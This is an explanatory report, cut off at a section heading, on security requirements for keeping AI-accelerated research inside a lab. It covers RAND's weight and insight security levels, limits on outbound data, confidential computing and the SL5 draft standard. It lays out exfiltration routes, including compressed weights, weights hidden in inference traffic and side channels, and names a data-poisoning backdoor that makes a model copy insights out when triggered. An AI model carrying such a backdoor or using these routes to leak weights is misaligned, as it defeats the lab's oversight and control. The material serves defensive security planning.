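# Security Requirements for Keeping AI-Accelerated Research Inside a Lab

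## What must stay inside, who wants it, and what keeping it would achieve

AI-accelerated research is research in which AI systems do enough of the work to speed it up. Much of it is research on AI itself, done inside a few companies. A company may want to use its results for a chosen purpose first, such as testing safety methods or repairing software before anyone attacks it. It can do so only while rivals, criminals and foreign governments lack the same results. Security requirements are the measures that would keep the results from them, including limits on who may open a file or enter a room, checks on staff, and rules on what researchers publish. These measures range from ordinary office practice to something like the secrecy of a military programme, and how much a lab needs depends on what it holds and who is trying to get it.

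Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's filing with US securities regulators. Daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's share of tasks. For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By this measure,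 Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were working on the main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story.

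A Claude model's grading of Claude's contribution is weak evidence on its own. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The uncertainty is wide. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times once the comparison includes other labs' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. A forty-five-fold increase in code has therefore accompanied a rough doubling in the rate of progress, which a rival would still have strong reason to want.

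Anthropic's redactions show how much a rival would want this research. The company had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can pay to use a released model, but they can't buy the unreleased model that helps to build the next one, or the record of which experiments failed. More of that record probably now exists in writing, since agents work through files and messages. Anthropic could sort its research into 542 categories of task using its own documents, and an intruder with the same documents could do the same.

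### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to RAND (2024), a US research institute, a thief who copies them needs only two more things to run the model, computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. Running the model then cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, while training had cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief avoids the training cost and also escapes the filters and monitoring that a lab puts around its product. The lab cannot take back leaked weights, and RAND counted at least one such leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day.

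Stolen weights are worth more when the model can do research. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner described the worst case as the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights just before progress takes off, because the thief could then automate its own research even from far behind. He thought the theft of GPT-4 would matter little. Models in late 2026 lie between those two cases. They lead about a quarter of one lab's research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The thief would still need the chips to run automated researchers in large numbers, so a state with big data centres could get far more out of the weights than a criminal gang could.

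Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes architectures, ways of curating data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. A stolen insight lets the thief build better models again and again, though it doesn't provide a working one. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. If someone had stolen the core of that method before it was published, every large language model they trained afterwards would have been more usable.

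A rival who is a year behind on algorithms and steals that year's insights gains roughly as much as it would from tripling its cluster. This estimate comes from language models from 2012 to 2023, for which the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. Over a similar period, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so the two together multiply "effective compute" by about fifteen a year. The estimate overstates what most thefts would bring, because the threefold figure covers progress across the whole field, including published research. It also applies only to a thief with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use the insights, though a thief without them could still sell the insights to someone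 who has them.

The remaining asset is the output of research on subjects other than AI, such as a proof, a flaw in a widely used program, or a design for a molecule. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that its researchers, with Claude's help, had worked out the structure of a protein shell assembled in bacteria-like cells and had cut the purification of such particles from about three days to 90 minutes, 金融界 reports. Stealing that procedure would not give the thief a model or a way to build one. For many results, theft does little harm beyond the loss of credit or a patent. Theft of a software flaw can do more harm if the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker does not yet know about it. An attacker who steals a description of one can start to exploit it without a large computer or a training run.

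Neither RAND report sets security levels for results of this kind, but the form a result takes suggests which precautions carry over. Weights run to terabytes, so a lab can watch for that much data leaving. An insight or a research result may fit in a few spoken sentences, though some results are large datasets or long proofs. Labs therefore need different controls for weights and insights, and a lab can guard its weights well and still lose its best ideas through conversation. Protecting insights without protecting weights is harder, because someone with a copy of the weights can learn some of the techniques used to make them.

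### What a lead is for

Differential use means using a capability or a research result for chosen purposes while others do not yet have it. The idea comes from differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Bostrom argued that even if people cannot stop a dangerous technology, they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors turned this into a principle for governments and funders, citing low-emission energy as a technology that societies had deliberately advanced to reduce the risks of another. Unlike these proposals, which concern the order in which different technologies arrive, differential use concerns who gets a given technology first.

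It works only under a condition. Call the lead time L: the time between a lab's having something and the first unwanted party's having it. Call the time that the protective work takes W. Then differential use requires

L > W.

W is easy to underestimate because it runs until the protection is in place. If a lab's model finds a flaw in a common program, the maker may write a repair within a week, but W lasts until most users have installed it. RAND's list of ways to attack a lab begins with flaws that already have a repair but that the victim has not yet fixed. For research on making AI systems safe, nobody knows how long W is. AI can shorten W by doing some of the protective work, but if rivals have comparable AI, it also shortens L, because they reach the result sooner on their own.

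Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy depends on whether the lead it protects is long enough for safety work. He thinks a lead of one to two years over China would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would mean a breakneck race with no room for it. Those figures reflect his judgement of how long the safety work takes, so a reader who thinks it takes five years, or five weeks, should reach a different conclusion about how much security is worthwhile.

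A lab must also use its lead for the purpose that justified it. According to KSL, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the computing power used by AI-run research. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, and because safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This commercial pressure gives a company a strong reason to use its lead to get further ahead rather than for safety.

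### Five ways to lose it

A capability or insight can reach an unwanted party by five routes.

- **Theft.** Someone breaks in, bribes an employee, plants a spy or compromises a supplier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 such methods, though their list also takes in leaks by some of the routes below.
- **Departing staff.** A researcher changes jobs and takes along what they remember. The experts whom RAND consulted rated former employees as a feasible source even for the least capable attackers.
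- **Publication.** The lab releases a paper, a talk or the weights themselves. Much of this is deliberate, but conference talks also give away more than the speaker intended.
- **Observation of products.** Outsiders study a released model's answers, speed and benchmark scores and infer how it works. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was easy to notice and copy once such models were on sale. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.
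- **Independent discovery.** Another group finds the same thing unaided. Some insights stay exclusive for weeks and others for years.

The fastest route sets the lead time:

L = min(theft, departure, publication, observation, discovery).

The value of spending on protection against spies therefore depends on how soon a rival would make the same discovery independently. Suppose a spy would obtain a technique after three months and a rival lab would find it independently after six. Perfect protection against spies then extends the lead by three months. If the rival would have found it after two months, the same protection adds nothing. A lab that wants a longer lead has to know which route is fastest for each asset. Model weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and discovering them independently means, in practice, training a model of equal ability, which is very expensive. Discovering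 a software flaw independently may take only one other capable model examining the same program.

Several slow routes can also add up to a fast one. If each of the five has only a 10% chance of delivering the secret within a year, and the chances are independent, the secret has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of lasting the year.

### Attackers and security levels

Those who might want a lab's assets have very different resources. A hobbyist may try leaked passwords, a criminal group may hope to sell what it finds, and a rival company may want the recipe for the next model. Governments have the most to spend. RAND's 2024 report cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. To compare attackers, RAND sorted operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each describing a single operation against a single target.

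| Class | Staff | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial espionage, disgruntled employees |
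| OC4 | 100 people across hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets understate what states can do. An intelligence agency that already has tools and a network of access pays only the extra cost of using them again, and at OC4 and OC5 it can also use legal cover and intercepted communications. OC3 includes insiders as well as syndicates because RAND judged that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though a senior researcher who turns against the lab has far less hacking skill than a syndicate.

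Each security level is defined by the attacker it should stop. A system at level 3 can probably thwart OC3 operations, and each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND labels the levels WSL1 to WSL5 for weights and ISL1 to ISL5 for insights. The insight levels add measures to suitable protection for the weights. The two numbers need not match, so a lab that thinks spies are mainly after its weights might choose WSL4 and ISL2. RAND makes a weaker claim for level 5, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

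The word "most" matters at level 4 as well, because the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a lab defeats 95% of them, twenty independent attempts still have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). A security level therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of months of lead, because the lead also depends on how often attackers try, which depends on how much they think the lab has worth stealing.

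The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists for the weights report and gathered the views of 20 for the insights report. The interviewees agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, where the evidence is mostly secret. The insights workshop took place in May 2025, and nine months later Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's research. Both reports also measure an operation by its human staff, but an attacker with capable AI agents may need far fewer than a hundred people for an OC4 operation.

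## Model weights: protecting a very large file

Weights are the easiest of a lab's valuable assets to protect, mostly because the file is so large and so few people need to read it. A customer needs only the model's answers. An engineer who is fine-tuning the model (training it further for some purpose) needs to send data in and get error signals back. A lab can build software that does these jobs without handing over the file. It cannot do the same for a model's architecture, a short description that researchers have to know to improve the model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario of AI development through 2027, compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of a lab's most useful recent secrets. Dean puts the ratio at about a million, but the two sizes differ by a factor of two billion.

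Weights are hard to protect because they are in constant use. A lab has to load them into the memory of many chips whenever it trains or runs the model, so it can't keep them locked away. Every copy needs strong protection because a thief can target the least secure one. RAND counts five settings that need protection: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations on another organisation's premises.

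### How RAND built the levels

The five security levels come from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and six people from the security industry. With their help, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-ins. The list includes a method if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that are not public.

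The experts then scored each method for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of succeeding with the method against an average technology company, and a 5 means more than 80%. A countermeasure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it counters. For example, using leverage over the organisation scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so investor vetting first appears at WSL4. Eight of the 38 methods are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may never have thought about them. RAND warns that the scores may be too low, because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public.

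The resulting benchmarks are long lists of measures. The table gives the additions at each level that bear most directly on the weights.

| Level | Where the weights are | Who and what can reach them | Depth of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers, with best-effort encryption | Relevant groups of employees; the system logs each access | A security team of perhaps one person |
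| WSL2 | On servers only, never on laptops | The whole relevant development team, using hardware security keys | A qualified team on call day and night |
| WSL3 | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Limited numbers of people, through software that makes copying hard | Two independent layers; a security team of 24 or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| WSL4 | In physically separate installations | Simple special-purpose hardware at every outside connection | Four independent layers; a team of about 100 |
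| WSL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in tamperproof modules that nobody has yet built | Nobody alone; armed guards at all times | Eight independent layers; a group that hunts for unknown software flaws |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. RAND asks for more layers at higher security levels because a state may have many zero-days, and each one can defeat a layer without warning. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so better software defences don't help against a bribed technician.

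### Fewer copies, fewer people, two signatures

At WSL2, a researcher may still copy the weights to another server for an experiment, and the lab may not have a record of every copy. The lab only has to either block copies that break its security rules or regularly search its network for them. At WSL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central locations, and any new full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. This eliminates forgotten copies on badly guarded machines. The official copies are still exposed, but the lab knows where they are, which most other controls depend on.

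RAND also limits how many people can have each kind of access at WSL3. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. For comparison, Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 about 1,000 employees at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with weights in their daily research. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

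Programs that read the weights need limits too. If a program returns the single weight at a given position in the file, someone can run it a trillion times and reassemble the model. RAND therefore proposes that researchers work through narrow interfaces. For fine-tuning, one interface accepts an input and returns the output of the model's last layer, and another accepts error signals and passes them back through the model. Many popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, fail the benchmark because they need full access to the weights. Interpretability is part of safety work, so a lab that wants to use its lead for safety has to rebuild these tools or send its safety researchers to an isolated room.

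Two-person authorisation covers the remaining access. At WSL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. This stops a lone insider or an outsider who has taken over one employee's laptop. An outsider with several laptops could propose and approve a change overnight, so WSL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours during which other staff can block it. Two colluding employees can still get a change through, as can anyone who bypasses the approval system. Human approval could also become a formality as the volume of code grows, unless the lab keeps the security-critical part small enough to read. At Anthropic, daily code per engineer has risen more than forty-five-fold since 2024.

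### Limits on what leaves

An attacker who gets past these controls still has to move the file out. The time this takes is

T = S / (c × r),

where S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the attacker can shrink them, and r is the rate at which the attacker can send data out. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second they leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, and the security team may learn of the theft only when it is over. At one megabyte a second the same file takes two million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the team a fair chance to notice.

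A limit on outbound data holds even against attacks that nobody has foreseen. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that. Dean considers restricting the fast connections out of data centres to be the main challenge in reaching WSL3.

RAND proposes limits far below a megabyte a second. At WSL3, researchers who run arbitrary code on the weights could take out no more than about 1% of the file's size a year. The WSL4 limit is looser, perhaps 5% a year, but it covers every continuous connection to the outside. Hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable enforces it, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. At WSL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by any means. The table shows how long a thief using the full allowance would need to take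 out a two-terabyte model under each limit.

| Limit on outbound data | Full file (2 TB) | Copy at a quarter of the size (500 GB) | Copy at a tenth of the size (200 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 50 GB a month | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the full file a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
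| 1% of the full file a year | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |

A thief could realistically steal a smaller copy of the model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits but still perform decently at four, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Many are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for any one piece of text, and RAND thinks that a portion such as 25% might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the stored size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a weakness of transfer limits, and recommends adding traffic inspection, hardware protections and limits on transfers between a lab's own servers.

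The 50-gigabyte allowance looks oddly generous for the highest level, since four months of it could hold a usable model. At that level, RAND relies on inspection. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and each disc or drive that carries it must hold no more than 1% of the full weights. An example RAND gives for WSL3 is harder to defend. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher and a cap of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model.

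A limit on outbound data also has to work for as long as an intruder might go unnoticed. Most of the advanced groups that RAND describes stay inside a system undetected for years. To stop an intruder from sending out 200 gigabytes over two years, a lab would have to keep the outbound rate below 3.2 kilobytes a second, about half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

A public chatbot cannot operate at that speed. Suppose a service sends its users a million tokens a second, at four bytes each. An attacker who managed to replace those four megabytes a second of text with weights could move two terabytes in under six days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies an attacker who fully controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice outside. The enormous number of requests that users expect to make each day helps the attacker, but the weights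 are large, which makes them harder to smuggle out. A model's computations and output are also largely predictable, so a lab can check whether the answers are what the model should have produced. The analysis does not cover other routes out, such as signals hidden in the timing of answers or a developer's laptop.

A lab can also shrink its legitimate traffic. Text compresses much better than weights, so a lab that compresses its outputs can set a tighter limit without cutting off its users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the most capable model should never write to the outside. It would only give very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text.

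RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, their value seems to depend heavily on how the lab uses its model. A lab can keep most of the output inside the building if it uses its best model only for its own research, but it must let a lot of data out if it sells that model to millions of people. Even a lab that kept its model for internal research would lose the protection if capable models became small. A 20-gigabyte model could be copied out in under six hours at one megabyte a second, and Dean expected frontier models to start shrinking during 2027 as AI sped up efficiency research. Limits on weights also don't stop distillation, which copies a model's abilities from its ordinary answers.

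### Encryption in use, isolation and hardware checks

Limits on outbound traffic do not protect the weights from someone who can read them inside the data centre, such as a technician with physical access to the chips. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's version, the hardware generates the decryption key inside this environment and never releases it. The environment runs only code that the lab has audited and signed, and that code can output the model's answers but not the weights.

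RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production, and the versions for AI chips had no protection against physical attacks. Progress since then has been partial. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for the highest level, chip makers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their products should resist. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation also depends on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that environment may be able to get at the weights on the AI chip.

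Another weakness is that an attacker who controls the host computer might run signed code in an order that leaks the weights, even if each operation is harmless and authorised. Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design, checks the sequence of tasks and doesn't rely on trusting the main processor. Alternatively, a lab could allow only large fixed routines that it has verified as leak-free, but this would complicate its engineers' work.

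Chips also leak information through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its running time, power use or radio emissions. RAND cites a 2023 paper on side-channel attacks between AI chips in the same machine. At WSL5, RAND asks for computations that take the same time whatever the values of the weights, and for random noise and delays on outside connections.

An isolated network, with no connection to the outside world, stops attackers who work only remotely. Someone has to carry the data out or smuggle in a device that transmits it. States have managed this before, and RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among the heavily defended targets that attackers breached. Isolation also prevents a lab from selling access to the model over the internet. For WSL5, RAND proposes a tamperproof module that would hold the weights and allow only answers and limited fine-tuning,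 but it knew of no existing device of this kind. Until one exists, a lab that wants the strongest isolation for a model has to give up the income from offering it to the public.

All of these measures assume that the hardware does what its maker claims. An attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can build in a way around every other control. RAND asks for reputable suppliers at WSL3 and for an audit of the source code in all hardware at WSL4, where it found an especially large gap for AI chips and network cards. At WSL5, a lab would build its own hardware or buy it from suppliers vetted by a source such as the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling works well for finding a design fault, which every chip shares, but poorly for finding sabotage of a few chips. If ten chips out of ten thousand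 were altered and the lab tested a hundred, it would have about a 10% chance of picking any of them. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical parts by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants labs to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, dated March 2026, therefore covers only what takes longest to prepare. Labs can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished data centre, chip makers have to design security features in before a chip goes into production, and labs need time to vet the people who will look after the weights.

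The draft has 43 controls in ten families. Thiergart and colleagues wrote them as additions to the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. They expect a complete standard to also include most of the controls in existing high-security rules. They name a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary user. At that point, they argue, a model's economic value comes increasingly from research inside the lab rather than from customers, so the lab gives up less by cutting the network off from customers.

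In the design, the whole research network has no outside connections and sits in rooms built to the US government's standards for secret intelligence work. The rooms have interlocking double doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", each confined to a single building, which hold the weights and the chips that use them. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by AI models run on confined machines outside the enclaves, so that research can still move quickly.

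A physical cap on data leaving each enclave is meant to hold even if every alarm fails. The draft sets no figure for the cap, which works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the research needs. That may not be true for long in a lab full of AI agents. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents wrote 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, they would produce six megabytes a second, or the size of a two-terabyte model in about four days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, or having the best model send out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. Either step would give researchers outside the enclave less of the model's work. A thief who got the weights across the boundary would still be inside the isolated network and would need another way out.

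Training across several sites would be disrupted more, because enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may make geographically distributed training infeasible. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state attacker, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

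Some parts of the plan may need government help. Private companies have limited means of checking a person's background, so the draft proposes its own version of the US security-clearance questionnaire, with interviews for the most sensitive posts, but acknowledges that this may not be enough. Only companies that work for the government can use the Trusted Foundry programme, which could supply some components, or the strongest encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency. RAND also expected WSL5 to need help from the national security community, and most security professionals Dean polled at AI security workshops agreed that WSL5 would probably take government assistance. Dean's scenario allows about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5 with top-priority government backing.

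The draft would also let a company's own security chief certify that its buildings comply. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

### The dispute over state-proof security

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Some of its experts thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that the WSL3 measures were enough to stop everyone. Such wide disagreement among specialists is a reason to distrust precise claims about the top levels.

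The pessimists can point to US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which all invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches. A top state will also have attack methods that are on no public list, and the weights have to be in use every day. The measures that matter most at the highest security levels, such as isolation and control of the hardware supply, reduce speed and convenience the most, so a company under commercial pressure may adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's experts disagreed most about the WSL4 and WSL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

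The usual reply is that a security level describes the attacker's odds and costs, and does not mean that theft is impossible. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights within two months. If the attacker tries again every two months with the same odds, the chance that the weights are still safe after two years is 0.95^12, or 54%. The chance of theft reaches one half after about 27 months, compared with about six months for a lab that has an 80% chance of holding out in each period. Neither lab can rule out theft by a state, but only the lab with the 95% chance is likely to keep the one- to two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for safety work.

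This reply answers the claim that imperfect security is worthless, but it doesn't show that any lab can reach 95%. Nobody has a good way to measure the figure, because even the skilled testers a lab can hire don't have a billion dollars and years to spend on an attack. A stronger argument is that even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a state that needs one to steal a lab's weights must give up some other target. How long that deters a state depends on how much it values the weights, which become more valuable as the models take over more of the research.

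## Algorithmic insights: protecting what fits in a conversation

Limiting outbound data does almost nothing to protect an idea that a researcher can explain over the phone. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting such ideas. They mention insights that someone could share in a 30-minute call, and note that knowing what doesn't work is also valuable, since a rival who hears about a failed experiment can skip it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. Amodei wanted the US government's help against spies at the time, so he had a reason to pick a striking figure.

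### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel ideas that materially improve AI systems, along with the code that implements them. They exclude weights and raw data. They also exclude public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard way to calculate how each weight should change during training), unless a lab has built it into something proprietary.

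Algorithmic insights apply at different stages of a model's life. Some improve the main training run. In 2022, for example, researchers found that for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. A rival lab could have applied this finding in its next training run after hearing that one sentence.

Other insights improve a model after its main training. Low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model, comes down to one line of algebra:

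W′ = W + BA.

W is a grid of weights, say 4,096 by 4,096. B and A are smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The developer keeps W fixed and trains only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

The remaining insights make a finished model faster, better or cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than having the large model generate them one at a time. These examples and the others in RAND's catalogue are all public, so outsiders can only assume that secret insights are similar.

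How hard an insight is to protect depends partly on its size. One person can memorise a trick that takes a few sentences to explain, but not a training system of 50,000 lines of code. Even that code, at 40 bytes a line, is only two megabytes, a millionth the size of a two-terabyte model's weights. An insight is also harder to protect when more people need it. A small team can keep some techniques to itself, but many are useless until engineers across the company apply them, and each engineer is another person an attacker could bribe or deceive.

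An insight may also exist in several forms. A training recipe can sit in a code repository, a design document, a set of slides for managers and the heads of the people who wrote it. A thief can steal the code, photograph the slides or get one of those people to talk, and blocking two of these routes leaves the third open. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define levels of protection for a whole organisation instead of matching particular controls to particular kinds of insight. Some insights also show in a product's behaviour, and no internal control can hide those once the product is on sale.

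An insight is also a better target if it works on many kinds of model and chip rather than only on the lab's own, and if it will stay useful for longer. A technique that will be obsolete in three months may not be worth an expensive operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer architecture that most language models use, was one of the most important insights in the field, yet workshop participants thought an idea of that kind could leak through a chat at a party.

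### What the experts said, and how far to trust it

Ten of the study's 20 specialists attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Before the workshop, the participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which security measures would help. RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attackers with those for defences. A large gap suggested that the draft requirements for a security level were too weak or too strong, so RAND adjusted them.

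Of the 44 methods of attack on the final list, 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones show what changes when the target is small:

- **Elicitation.** Someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation until a researcher gives away a technical detail.
- **Former employees.** People who leave take what they know with them.
- **Surveillance from outside.** An attacker uses a telescope, a drone or a directional microphone.
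- **Surveillance from inside.** An attacker hides a camera or microphone in a room where researchers talk.
- **Shoulder surfing.** Someone reads a screen or whiteboard in passing.
- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker plants data that makes a model copy insights to a less secure place when it meets some trigger.

Most of these methods can work well for stealing a diagram or a few lines of code, though they would be impractical for two terabytes of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment in which testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to get sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

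The participants' top concern was human intelligence, meaning espionage that works through people. They worried about bribes, planted employees, and staff who say too much at a conference or dinner without knowing that someone is collecting information. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The participants also judged that even an amateur could use several methods that rely mostly on the defender's mistakes, such as finding an exposed password, exploiting a badly configured server, or tampering with open-source software that the lab downloads.

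A study like this is a good way to find holes in a defence, because people who have run espionage operations or defended companies against them can point out a route that a lab's engineers have never considered. Most of the methods on the list have been used in a documented case. But RAND did not collect a set of thefts from AI labs or test any of the five levels against an attack, so the study is poor evidence of how often labs lose insights or which route accounts for most of the losses.

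If the report's scores come from adding up yes-or-no answers, they measure how many experts thought an attack was feasible, not how likely it is to succeed. Everyone on the panel might agree that a method could work but still expect it to fail most of the time. In the weights study, by contrast, a score of 5 meant a chance of success above 80%. Readers also can't see how divided the panel was, because the appendix that the report cites for the full scores doesn't contain any.

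The panel also knew more about attacks than about research. RAND lists four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one person under AI research and one under AI safety. The panel's ranking of the threats therefore deserves more weight than its judgment of how the countermeasures would affect a research team.

### Measuring the theft of an idea

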